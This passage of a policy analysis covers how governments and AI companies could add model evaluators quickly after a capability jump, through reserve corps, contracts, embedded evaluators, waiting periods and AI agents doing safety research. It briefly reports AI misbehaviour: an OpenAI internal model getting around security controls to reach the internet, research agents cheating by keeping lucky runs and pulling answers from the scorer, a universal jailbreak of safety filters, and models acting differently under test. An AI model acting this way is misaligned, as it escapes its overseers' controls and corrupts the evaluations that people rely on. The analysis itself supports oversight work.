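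Company staff can receive expert appointments, but the rule against appointees doing permanent employees' work would be awkward for CAISI. Its permanent staff evaluate models, so the agency couldn't bring in 40 consultants to evaluate more of them. This route better suits a specialist the agency doesn't already employ, such as an engineer who knows power-grid software.

Schedule A is a group of exceptions to the normal hiring rules. The exception for critical needs could bring people in within days or a couple of weeks, but they could stay for only 60 days. In the running example, forty former evaluators would add only 55 expert-months if they had to leave after two months, instead of 135 expert-months over four months. Another Schedule A exception lets agencies hire university faculty to do scientific work for up to 130 working days a year.

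The three-to-six-month average is for ordinary times, so a determined agency could probably beat it. But new staff normally wait a few more weeks for badges, computers and accounts. Federal recruiting teams are also often short-staffed, and many recruiters don't know enough about AI to recognise a strong researcher, especially one without an advanced degree. An agency could reduce this problem cheaply by employing one or two recruiters who know the field.

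### Clearances and citizenship

A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. People who already have a clearance can still wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it.

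Some agencies grant interim clearances after a first check of the paperwork, which can save several months. One interviewee said the Pentagon had recently cut the wait for these to days or weeks. But some agencies let holders see so little that an interim clearance is hardly worth having.

Agencies also often reject applicants who have used an illegal drug within the past year, even if it was marijuana and their state allows it. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI and their co-authors want agencies to look back over a shorter period or grant more waivers to people with rare skills.

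Only US citizens can get a security clearance. According to the study, most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad. Many immigrants become citizens, so the rule excludes fewer people than that figure suggests, but it still excludes a large part of the field.

Not everyone in a reserve needs a clearance, though. The researchers prefer to clear people in advance because nobody can predict what a crisis will involve, which makes sense when preparing for an attack by a foreign state. After a capability jump, however, much of the work is reading transcripts and running ordinary cyber tests. An agency could give this work to uncleared reservists, including foreigners, and save its cleared ones for tests that draw on secret information about weapons. It should still start clearing that smaller group early, because a first Top Secret clearance costs the government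 a little over $5,000, a small expense compared with a six-month delay.

### Company shares and conflicts of interest

A criminal law bars government employees from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or in rights to receive shares later. Under federal ethics rules, either can create a conflict of interest as soon as the company grants it, even if the employee can't sell it yet. Selling the shares can solve the problem, but few people would do that for a few weeks of public service.

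People who serve no more than 130 days a year can become Special Government Employees, who face looser rules and can keep drawing their regular employer's salary while they serve. The criminal law on financial interests still applies, although agencies can sometimes grant waivers. They also may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read this rule cautiously and tell staff that they cannot work on the same matter after they return. A professor who evaluates a model for the government might therefore have to give up related research.

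O'Brien and colleagues argue that short, technical assignments leave little opportunity for abuse. That is convincing for an engineer who removes a backdoor from a power company's software, but less so for an evaluator whose verdict might delay a product worth billions. An Anthropic employee who evaluates an OpenAI model could be delaying a competitor, and one who evaluates an Anthropic model is judging their own employer's work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest barriers that keep company staff away from certain information and decisions. An evaluation agency could go further by letting company staff build and run tests but leaving the conclusions to people with no stake in the result.

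### How a reserve corps would work

The study's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Congress would create and fund an office inside an existing agency, perhaps under a "National AI Incident Coordinator", and give it its own hiring powers. The government's personnel office could also set up a version under Schedule A, which would be faster but give less freedom over pay.

The office would recruit reservists by skill from companies, universities, research centres and nonprofits, and start their security clearances immediately. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs. About twice a year they would join federal agencies for a simulated crisis and a debriefing, possibly alongside a big AI conference that many of them would attend anyway. In a real crisis, agencies would send requests to the office, which would decide where to assign each reservist. Reservists would serve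 as Special Government Employees on government pay, which their employers could top up, and would have job protection similar to that of military reservists.

The 130-day limit leaves each reservist enough time to respond to one capability jump a year. A four-month call-up uses about 87 working days, leaving 43 for exercises and a refresher, but not enough for a second call-up of the same length. A reservist who unexpectedly goes over the limit keeps the special status for the rest of that year, which gives the agency some leeway. But the agency couldn't plan to use the same people for two long call-ups in a year, so if it expected two, it would need twice as many reservists.

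Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because people from different institutions don't know who gives the orders. Simulated crises should help with coordination, but they would do less to improve anyone's skill at evaluating models, so one of the two exercises should be a real model assessment.

The researchers compare four possible hosts but don't choose one. The White House would bring prestige, but it has little capacity to run such a programme and its priorities change quickly. The Energy Department has the scientists and long experience working with outsiders, but emergencies are not its main job. Homeland Security has emergency powers and already runs a surge force, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less likely to work for it. NIST, the standards institute, houses CAISI, which understands the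 work best but is small and overloaded.

For capability jumps, the reservists should train with the evaluators they will work beside, which favours NIST. But NIST's CAISI lost staff and leaders in 2026, so it is a weaker choice than it was when the study came out. As a compromise, the Energy Department could handle clearances and payroll while CAISI picks and trains the reservists.

### Standby contracts and a Tech Force Reserve

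An agency can also keep outside experts on a "zero-hour" contract. The agency clears them and issues their badges in advance, and they bill only for the hours they work. On a larger scale, several firms can win places on a framework contract and then compete for individual orders. The framework usually takes several months or more to set up. Experts told the researchers that each order then takes weeks, or one to two months at worst. That is slower than the FDIC managed, but much faster than choosing a supplier under the ordinary rules, which can take up to two years.

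Most of the personal conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to contractors' employees. But contractors cannot direct federal staff or make decisions for the government, and an agency must have enough experts of its own to judge their work and "formulate alternatives". The law therefore requires an agency that relies on contractors to keep something like a cadre. At its current size, CAISI could properly supervise only a limited number of contractors.

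A part-time reserve could also grow out of the US Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025 to put about 1,000 technologists at a time into federal agencies for one or two years. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026) proposes a Tech Force Reserve whose members would keep their private-sector jobs and serve up to 130 days a year. Under the proposal, Congress would give the Pentagon $100 million for a pilot, though the Pentagon could start a smaller one under existing law. The paper comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, so the idea of a reserve has support beyond AI safety groups.

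More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the Tech Force in its first month. That is encouraging, but expressing interest requires no commitment, and few of those people are likely to have evaluated an advanced model. Mahmood also wants the reserve mainly to help agencies adopt AI, which takes different skills from testing whether a model is dangerous. His proposal to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on hiring and pay may suit evaluation better. Twenty is almost as many people as CAISI employs.

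### When companies need the same people

The study acknowledges that all these schemes could fail if AI companies and universities keep their experts in a crisis. Under the personnel act, the lending institution can end an assignment at any time. One expert said academics sometimes struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times with plenty of notice.

A reserve corps with job protection would keep employers from blocking a member's service, because they could not dismiss someone for reporting for duty. But the member might still not want to go. A safety researcher whose company has just built an alarming model may feel, perhaps rightly, more useful staying there. The Tech Force Reserve has the same weakness, and the Pentagon would probably want its own reservists first.

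Zero-hour contracts bind the supplier more firmly, but if it fails to send an evaluator, a lawsuit won't provide one within days. A supplier under pressure could also send its least useful people, as some American colonels did in 1943. It would help if the contract named individuals and gave the government first claim on them.

A company whose own model caused the crisis may be eager to lend staff, since helping could limit its legal liability and the damage to its reputation. But those staff would be the least independent experts available.

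Suppose an agency needs 40 people and has 70 on its list, half of them from AI companies. If none of the company staff come and the others decline at the same rate as FEMA's reservists did for Hurricane Irma (43 percent), only 20 people will arrive. To be safe, the agency would need 70 people from elsewhere, with any company staff as extras. The best source is probably the federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and parts of RAND, which don't sell AI models and where many staff already have clearances. Fewer of their staff have worked on the newest systems, so recruits from these centres would need more training.

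Under its AI Act, the European Union has a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of companies that provide AI systems. The European Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also appoint them to evaluate a model, and national governments can ask for their help.

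This design avoids most conflicts over company shares, but it excludes many of the people who know the latest models best. The panel's sixty experts also have to serve the Commission and 27 countries, which could all need them in the same month. The panel is mainly advisory, and its members have other work. Their willingness to give advice is poor evidence that they could leave that work for four months.

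### Small teams that nearly disappeared

The Department of Homeland Security quickly recruited a team of about 50 experts for an AI Corps in 2024, but it could not keep the team together through a change of government. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a number of them had left by late 2025, some by accepting the Trump administration's offer to staff who agreed to resign.

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, came close to a worse loss in January 2025. On the new administration's first day, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing employees who were still on probation. Virtually all of the institute's staff were on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter article that argued for keeping the institute. The mass firings did not happen, and the personnel office later clarified that it was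 not ordering agencies to dismiss anyone.

When a public body has just expanded, its new hires are on probation, as are some newly promoted managers. A government looking for quick savings could dismiss both the newcomers and their managers. Reservists are less exposed because they have other jobs, but a reserve still needs a few permanent staff to update the list of reservists and run exercises.

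Mahmood wants Congress to establish CAISI in law, partly to protect its mission from political turnover. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would do less to protect the staff's jobs. The FDIC has been established in law since the 1930s, yet its resolution staff were still cut in 2025.

### Who would call up the reserve

Someone has to decide when a capability jump is serious enough to call outside experts away from their jobs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended settling this in advance, with written plans that include "red-lines" or "triggers" for activating them. It also recommended a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security officials, and a clear division of work between agencies. A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues,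 2025) still found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

In the United States, the "Super Intelligence Force" is now an obvious candidate to decide on a call-up. President Trump announced it in October 2026, days after he met the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), and it had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the people who decide on a call-up might not know whether the evaluators need help.

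China's formal plans go further. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, finished that September, sort incidents into four levels of severity and divide the response into four phases: preparation, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's arrangements for preventing a catastrophe underdeveloped, because Chinese rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

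A voluntary framework from the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI may be more useful to an evaluation agency. It sets "yellow lines", where a model's abilities require more precautions, and "red lines", where the developer may have to restrict further development or release. An agency could link its reserve to similar lines. A yellow line might be the first time any model takes over a whole simulated network, as Mythos Preview did in April. The agency would put reservists on notice and start their refresher when a model crossed a yellow line, and call them up for the full period when one crossed a red line.

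Early warnings of this kind are worth some false alarms. A half-month refresher for forty people takes 20 expert-months, while calling up the same forty unnecessarily for four months takes 160. Eight false alarms therefore use as much expert time as one unnecessary call-up.

Test results cannot be the only trigger, partly because models may behave differently in tests and in use, as Somani and colleagues warn. Incident reports can also be a trigger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. All of these deadlines are far shorter than the time OpenAI took to tell Australia about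 the Medicare breach.

Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, and Somani and colleagues want AI companies to hold them too. Many exercises begin after somebody has declared the emergency, so they don't test the decision to declare one, which is the step RAND's researchers found missing. A better drill would start with an ambiguous test result late on a Friday. The organisers would measure how long someone with authority took to make a decision, and then how long 40 people took to log in and start work.

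### What the bills before Congress would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

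The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. That would require a much larger permanent staff than CAISI has now, so a reserve could only supplement that staff.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If a new generation of models came out every four months, four would be released in that time. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. It looks more reasonable for recruitment, because an agency could easily need that long to hire people and clear them for Top Secret work.

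The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, but the new evaluators who could advise whether to stop a model would not be available for more than a year. A reserve could fill part of that gap. An order that delayed a release by two months would give reservists time to arrive and finish their refresher, and their findings would give the Secretary better grounds to lift or extend the order.

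Demand for evaluators will rise sooner than that. The Super Intelligence Force has told the leading AI developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors will have to come largely from the same nonprofits, universities and security firms that a reserve would recruit from. Auditing should eventually train more evaluators, but in 2027 it will probably make them harder to borrow.

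Agencies can start preparing without a new law. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that they list the AI security experts they already employ. They could also look for existing contracts that allow them to redirect staff in a crisis, and ask the personnel office for a Schedule A exception designed for AI specialists. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that agencies could do all this within months.

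## What AI companies can expand, and how long they can wait

An AI company could switch some of its researchers to safety work within a day, because they already have badges, computers and access to the model. A government that wants more evaluators has to recruit them, clear them and get them that access. The companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. They give much less detail about who would build and check those safeguards at short notice, so past conduct is better evidence of what companies would do.

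### Moving researchers to safety work

Companies can move people quickly when a competitor alarms them. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google was catching up. He postponed work on advertising and encouraged temporary transfers to the teams improving ChatGPT, according to the Wall Street Journal. There seems to be no public record of any large AI company making a comparable transfer into safety work.

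Many of the skills of researchers who improve models would transfer to safety work. These researchers regularly work to get the best performance out of models, which evaluators must also do when they look for dangerous abilities. They would probably be less likely than most newcomers to stop too soon and report that a dangerous model is harmless. They can also run large experiments and find faults in training. They would need longer to learn interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or how to judge which abilities would really help someone build a weapon.

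When capability researchers move to safety work, their habits may be a bigger problem than their skills. They are used to trying to raise scores, not looking for reasons why a good score might be misleading. Some would also be judging a model they had helped to train. The company's permanent safety staff should therefore supervise them and write the conclusions. At the running example's ratio of two newcomers to each safety researcher, a company with 200 safety researchers could take in 400 colleagues, many times CAISI's whole staff. The limit would be management's willingness to stop other work.

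### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Computing power should be even easier to reassign. A training run saves its progress regularly, so a company can pause it, lend the chips to safety researchers and resume later. Even so, the best-known promise to reserve computing power for safety went badly.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never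 given it close to 20 percent.

OpenAI had four years to keep the promise, so it had not formally missed a deadline. But the wording did not make clear whether the team would get 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years. The promise also covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's supply later grew tenfold, the full pledge would have come to 2 percent of the total. A more useful promise would state a number of chip-hours a month and let an outsider check the records.

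### Red-teamers and contractors from outside

Companies already use outsiders to supplement their own testing. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of skills including deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. It also has a network of individual red-teamers and expected to use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. The GPT-4o system card, a safety document published with the model, describes more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries. Such a network brings in people with many languages and professions, but a few hours of work a year will not keep them in practice.

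A narrow task can attract people quickly, as Anthropic showed in February 2025 when it invited the public to break a set of filters designed to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, or roughly 23 expert-months, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filters on every question. The contest needed few supervisors because software could check most attempts automatically, but no such check exists for whether a model is hiding its intentions.

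Contractors offer a larger and steadier supply of staff. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If Accenture spent its $200 million a year entirely on people, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, it could employ about 570, several times UK AISI's technical staff. So far, this spending is only expected. Accenture also makes money by helping clients adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so it has a reason to want those models to pass.

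### Evaluators already inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI companies have to an independent cadre. They already know a company's systems and people when something goes wrong. METR's inquiry into the July attack began 16 days after the attack ended, whereas an embedded team could start the same day.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gives up any veto over what METR publishes, though it can still require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details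 of how its models are built.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower.

| Evaluator and host | Size and length | Main task | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people, ongoing | risks, incidents and safety practices | redactions in agreed categories |
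| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people, four months | whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | two planned assessments | misbehaviour in a large training run, and monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
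| Goodfire at OpenAI | length not announced | what happens inside models during training | findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research plans two public reports. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies in the same article that no standards exist yet and that it expects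 to deepen these relationships.

Access to staff matters because employees know which records are worth asking for. Without their help, an outside team may thoroughly search the wrong records. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The pilot has just begun, so this is still a prediction. Apollo has the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work.

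Anthropic's more generous terms have already tested METR's independence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version that METR was allowed to read, Anthropic called a larger speed-up plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. But it also published a view unfavourable to Anthropic, that the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

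Readers had to take much of this on trust. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on a single internal report and was published without redactions, even though Anthropic had the right to veto it. Evaluators who see more commercial secrets will probably have more of their evidence cut.

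### Whether the embedded teams could grow

If each member of a six-person team took on two newcomers, the team could grow to 18. But the host company would have to admit them. OpenAI, for example, reviews and approves every Transluce employee who works on site, and it could be slow to approve more during an embarrassing incident. The agreements could solve this by naming a dozen extra people for each team, whom the company would screen now and admit on request.

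The evaluators' own organisations would also struggle to find those people. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies had an emergency in the same week, METR might have to move people from one team to the other, and moving two people would shrink a team of six by a third. Most of OpenAI's pilots are also temporary. Transluce's six-week pilot ends in January 2027 and Apollo's four-month pilot ends in about March, so if a jump came in April, OpenAI could have nobody from either group working inside the company.

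An embedded team could instead use the company's own researchers as fillers. Six evaluators could direct 12 researchers in running tests and searching transcripts, then check a sample of the work and write the findings themselves. This would be fast, and the company could hardly claim that its own staff were a security risk. Borrowed staff might steer the evaluators away from bad news, so the evaluators should choose the samples themselves.

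Money and familiarity could weaken assessors' independence more gradually. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other payment. However, Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much access it gets. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

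Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that examiners had deferred too much to the banks and had been reluctant to press their concerns. Those examiners had legal powers and a public employer, which METR's evaluators at Anthropic lack. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would help reduce such deference, though with each move they would lose some of the local knowledge that makes them useful.

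### Waiting instead of hiring

Delay can replace some of the extra staff. Twenty evaluators with three months do as much work as 60 with one month, and nobody has to train the other 40. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by IFP's count, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

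The letter did not define pacing. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. When a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research, protection against AI's harms, or useful applications. Pacing in this sense is partly redeployment. The signatures may be a rough list of people who would welcome a transfer, although some who signed might not be willing to leave their projects.

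In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about serious misbehaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, he says, so an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's November plan for legislation includes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The wait would not stop the company from selling the model, so evaluators worried about what customers might do with it would need the government to have a separate power to block a release, which Amodei also proposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that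 a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Anthropic is adopting a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment it may extend. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Both companies have delayed training rather than only promising to, but each chose the length of its own delay.

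### What 60 to 90 days would buy

A 60-day wait would give an agency time to run a half-month refresher for former evaluators and leave 45 days for testing. Even a 90-day wait would leave no time for testing by beginners who needed three months of training. Anthropic's 14-day wait would end before former evaluators had finished the refresher.

Inside the company, safety staff could use the new model for ordinary work under close monitoring. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only in such use, so two months of it should reveal more. The company could then repair its safeguards and have outsiders test them again. Embedded evaluators could check that nobody was using the model for forbidden research. That may be hard to judge because, as Amodei concedes, companies have long used AI for routine jobs that also help to build the next model, such as writing code to filter data.

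The wait would do less to slow AI progress as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week training delay by only two or three days, because other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delays add up because the wait applies to each successive model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

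Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, built by Lifland's group, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The time available after each jump matters more for staffing. A repeated 60-day wait would make that time predictable, so an agency could plan its call-ups around it.

### Objections, and the trouble with waiting alone

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The charge is that leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. In September Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

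His charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs that would burden small developers most. The waiting period applies only to models well ahead of earlier ones, so it would mainly hold back the leading companies, including Anthropic. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts act after the harm, and a company might not survive to pay for a catastrophe. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

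Other critics think the plan asks for far too little. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore need an international agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to a critical level of ability, in which case Anthropic's waits would total 84 days.

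The gap between the 60 days Amodei recommends for everyone and the 14 his own company, Anthropic, accepts is probably the best measure of competitive pressure. Reuters attributes the gap partly to investors, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before his announcement. If one company waits alone, its rivals can use their best models for research for weeks while it cannot. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

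AI companies could agree to delay their products together, but as competitors they would risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Until a law or an official exemption provides that support, an evaluation agency should plan on about two weeks' delay from a cautious company and none from the others.

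## Experiments with AI systems as extra safety staff

If the extra staff were AI agents, an agency could call them up in minutes, and no employer would object to losing workers. The agency's experts would instruct the agents and check their work instead of spending months training newcomers, so the limits would be computing power and the time needed for checking. Several experiments from 2026 give some idea of how well this works. Many come from Anthropic, which sells the models that did the work.

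### Research with a score at the end

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on a small version of the problem of how people can train a system more capable than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people and labelled examples, and a stronger model learned from those labels. A score of 0 meant that the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model access, or $22 an agent-hour.

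The agents developed their methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, for example by keeping lucky runs and by getting correct answers out of the scoring system.

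Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents work closer to a safety team's daily tasks. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering the user, and assigned five Claude agents to each for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with each one, and sent the results to a separate evaluator. Methods that damaged the model's general ability did not count. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

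For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no valid human idea scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

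Even allowing for these doubts, agents cost much less than researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 plus chips, while one idea from a researcher could cost $1,200.

The paper also has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). "Well-characterized" is an important condition because somebody had already worked out how to measure each behaviour, and such measures are often missing after a capability jump. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

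### Proofs that a program can check

Agents are most useful where a machine can check every step of their work. One example is formal verification, in which researchers prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. This used to be extremely slow. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls a computer's hardware), needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code.

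Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they rule out crashes and memory errors at these points for any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. If all fifteen named authors had worked on it full time for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year.

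Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. Someone reading a line a second would need about 25 working years to get through them, but nobody has to, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up while writing proofs, because the checker rejects the bad proof and the model tries again.

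The libraries are an imperfect comparison with seL4 because their proofs assume a simplified model of the computer and don't show that a library does its job correctly or has no other bugs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) is a better comparison. In it, two MIT researchers used Claude agents to verify a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines in 102 days, and found 11 bugs in it. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, that is just over half a person-year, or about a thirty-sixth of the labour that seL4 took. The two kernels differ, and the MIT proofs don't rule out one program leaking data to another. But those differences can hardly explain most of the reduction in labour, especially since the MIT kernel wasn't designed for verification.

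Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent their effort deciding what to prove and how to divide it up, and did not inspect the proofs. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. This work still required experts because a proof checker cannot check whether the theorem is the one people need. There are few such experts, and Zeldovich is also one of the fifteen people who wrote Anthropic's study.

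One person can now direct a project of this kind. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes how, in four weeks, a single researcher guided agents to build and verify a just-in-time compiler, which translates programs into machine code as they run. For part of the work, a coordinating agent wrote specifications, handed groups of functions to 22 other agents, usually about six at a time, and merged their work. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports a similar five-week project in which he reserved human attention for "statements, designs, and rulings".

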